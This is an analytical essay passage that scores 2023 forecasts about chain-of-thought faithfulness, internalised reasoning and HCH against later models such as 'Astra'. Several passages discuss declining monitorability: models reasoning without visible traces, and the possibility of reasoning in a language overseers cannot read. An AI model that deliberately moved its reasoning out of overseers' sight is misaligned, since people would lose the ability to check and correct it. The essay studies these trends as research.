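Neither forecast deserves much credit, because researchers had already published the pattern. On 18 July 2023, two weeks before the exchange, Lanham, Chen and colleagues reported in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that larger and more capable models gave less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks tested. Later evidence is mixed. Reasoning models mention hints more often than ordinary models do, which is evidence against a simple decline in faithfulness. But Taylor and colleagues found that several properties that make models monitorable were weakening in 2026, and Astra can now do without written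 reasoning on problems where GPT-5.5 needed it.

Habryka also predicted, more boldly, that models would learn to do internally what they had done in a chain of thought, and that this internal reasoning would take over. For a while this looked wrong. Later in the thread, after DeepSeek's first reasoning models had come out, another commenter called the prediction largely falsified for as long as transformers remain the main design. The commenter argued that transformers couldn't reliably combine even two facts without writing down the intermediate one, that combining three seemed out of the question, and that larger models were hardly better.

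In September 2026, Astra scored 100% without writing out its reasoning on a test that requires up to ten lookups in a row. GPT-5.5 had scored 63%. The lookups may be easier than the tests the commenter had in mind, but a fixed limit of two or three steps is no longer plausible.

Internal reasoning hasn't replaced visible reasoning, though, since the leading models still write thousands of tokens on hard problems. Habryka had replied to the commenter that models need visible reasoning only for problems at the limit of their ability and can easily internalise the rest. Christiano had said something similar in 2023. The remaining dispute is about how fast that limit moves.

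Cost may speed up the shift away from written reasoning. Inc. Russia reports that an OpenAI study of models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra found that they increasingly solve hard problems without writing out the steps in detail. OpenAI had earlier found that a smaller model with a long trace can sometimes match a stronger model with a short one. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computation, which matters to a company that answers millions of requests. In 2023, Habryka had already cited the pressure on models to give short responses as a reason to expect more internal planning.

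According to the same article, architecture is also one of the causes named in the study. This is hard to reconcile with The Stack's report that OpenAI is confident architecture did not cause the drop in Astra's monitorability.

### Roger's 20%

Fabien Roger's forecast from the same year is more cautious. Roger put the probability that all three Translucent Thoughts hypotheses are true at about 20%, assuming AI able to automate all cognitive tasks arrives before 2030. If the hypotheses were independent and equally likely, each would have a probability of about 58%.

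Nobody can score this forecast yet, and nobody ever will if no such AI arrives before 2030, because the forecast is conditional on that. A single outcome is also weak evidence about whether 20% was right.

Roger's reasons for doubt are easier to check. One was that reinforcement learning, given enough computing power, might prove much more powerful than expected. Models might then develop a better language for thinking than English, or stop needing written notes. The first part of this warning has come true, since reinforcement learning is now a central part of training. People can still read most of what the models write, so the second part has not come true so far, though invented jargon and shorter traces might be early signs of it.

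Roger also reported having seen no convincing example of a language model doing well, even with chain of thought, on tasks that take an experienced person more than a minute of sequential thought. Astra now seems to manage many tasks of this length without chain of thought.

A commenter on Roger's post with years of experience debugging complex systems made a forecast closer to HCH. The commenter expected at least 90% of the AI that competes with human professionals to consist of stateless parts, which remember nothing and see only the files they receive, because nothing else would be reliable enough. Roger gave a 5% chance to a strict version of this, in which developers train small, simple AIs separately for small, bounded tasks. As an example of a system that would not fit the strict version, Roger described one that writes 10,000 tokens to decide on its next step, makes five calls to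 other software, runs a Python script and then prompts a new model with the results.

That is a fair description of an agent in 2026. The commenter was right that the leading models keep nothing in their weights from one request to the next. But the picture of many small parts with narrow jobs, which is closer to Ought's trees, was less accurate than Roger's.

### Anticipation and accommodation

Someone anticipates a result if they state it beforehand, specifically enough that they could be proved wrong, and accommodates it if they fit a theory to it afterwards. A theory fitted afterwards may still be true, but the fit is weaker evidence for it, because whoever made the comparison could choose which features to compare and how strictly.

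Christiano anticipated reasoning models when he forecast a growing gap between snap answers and written reasoning. In 2023 that forecast could still have proved wrong, if models had quickly learned to do the same reasoning internally, as Habryka expected.

Saying that HCH explains o1 because both break hard steps into simpler ones fits the theory to o1 after the fact. HCH does not specify how long a member works or how much it may write down, so a trace can count as one member working for a long time or as a series of members who leave each other notes. The first description would have fitted o1's traces even if they had contained no subproblems.

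Anticipating a result also doesn't show that a particular theory deserves the credit. Chain of thought was well known by 2023. Christiano recalls in his post that people independently discovered it several times within two months of GPT-3's release, and that OpenAI had discussed it before training GPT-3. Someone who had never heard of HCH could have extended the trend and made the same forecast.

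### A prediction or a proposal?

The best case that HCH foresaw reasoning models rests on texts from 2015 and 2016. In a footnote to the 2023 post, Christiano points to a 2016 discussion of ALBA, an early design for amplification. In it, he says, models trained on human feedback solve harder problems by using chain of thought and splitting up tasks. He also mentions a post from early 2015 that, in his view, describes language model agents in essentially the form that seemed most plausible in 2023. He admits he is proud of how well that picture held up.

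That pride seems partly justified. In 2015 no language model could reason through a page of mathematics, and some of the most celebrated AI systems had learned to play video games by trial and error. Imagining capable AI that works by combining human-like steps in language took some foresight. But Christiano picked out these passages in 2023, after language model agents existed, and he says the 2015 post also contains distracting simplifications and extra details. Choosing the parts that match is a mild form of accommodation, even though the text is old.

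The other view is that HCH was a proposal for how to build AI, not a prediction about what companies would do. Christiano's 2016 definition supports this view, since he offered HCH as a precise stand-in for a person's enlightened judgment and as a target for training. His comments in the 2023 thread also support it. He guessed that human-level AI with chain of thought would probably not be competitive without further training. He recommended using chain of thought and decomposition to improve a model's answers, then training the model to give the improved answers directly, which is amplification followed by distillation.

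He saw a very good chance that this would also fall behind if the second step relied on imitation. He preferred reinforcement learning in which an overseer judges each action without waiting for its consequences. Even then, he saw a good chance that developers would have to find new techniques or "prudently incorporate outcomes". He expected competitors to overtake the proposal, so he was not predicting that everyone would adopt it. If HCH was only a proposal, the labs' choice of outcome rewards doesn't refute it, and the readable traces that came with that choice don't confirm it.

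This view fits HCH itself better, but it doesn't cover everything Christiano said. In the same thread he wrote that the world was moving "extremely far" towards AI that learns to imitate human cognitive steps and composes them into impressive performance, and he offered to bet on it. His prediction described the form of the reasoning well but the kind of training that would produce it poorly. He gave even odds on isolated subtasks, the feature that most clearly separates HCH from other pictures of thinking in words.
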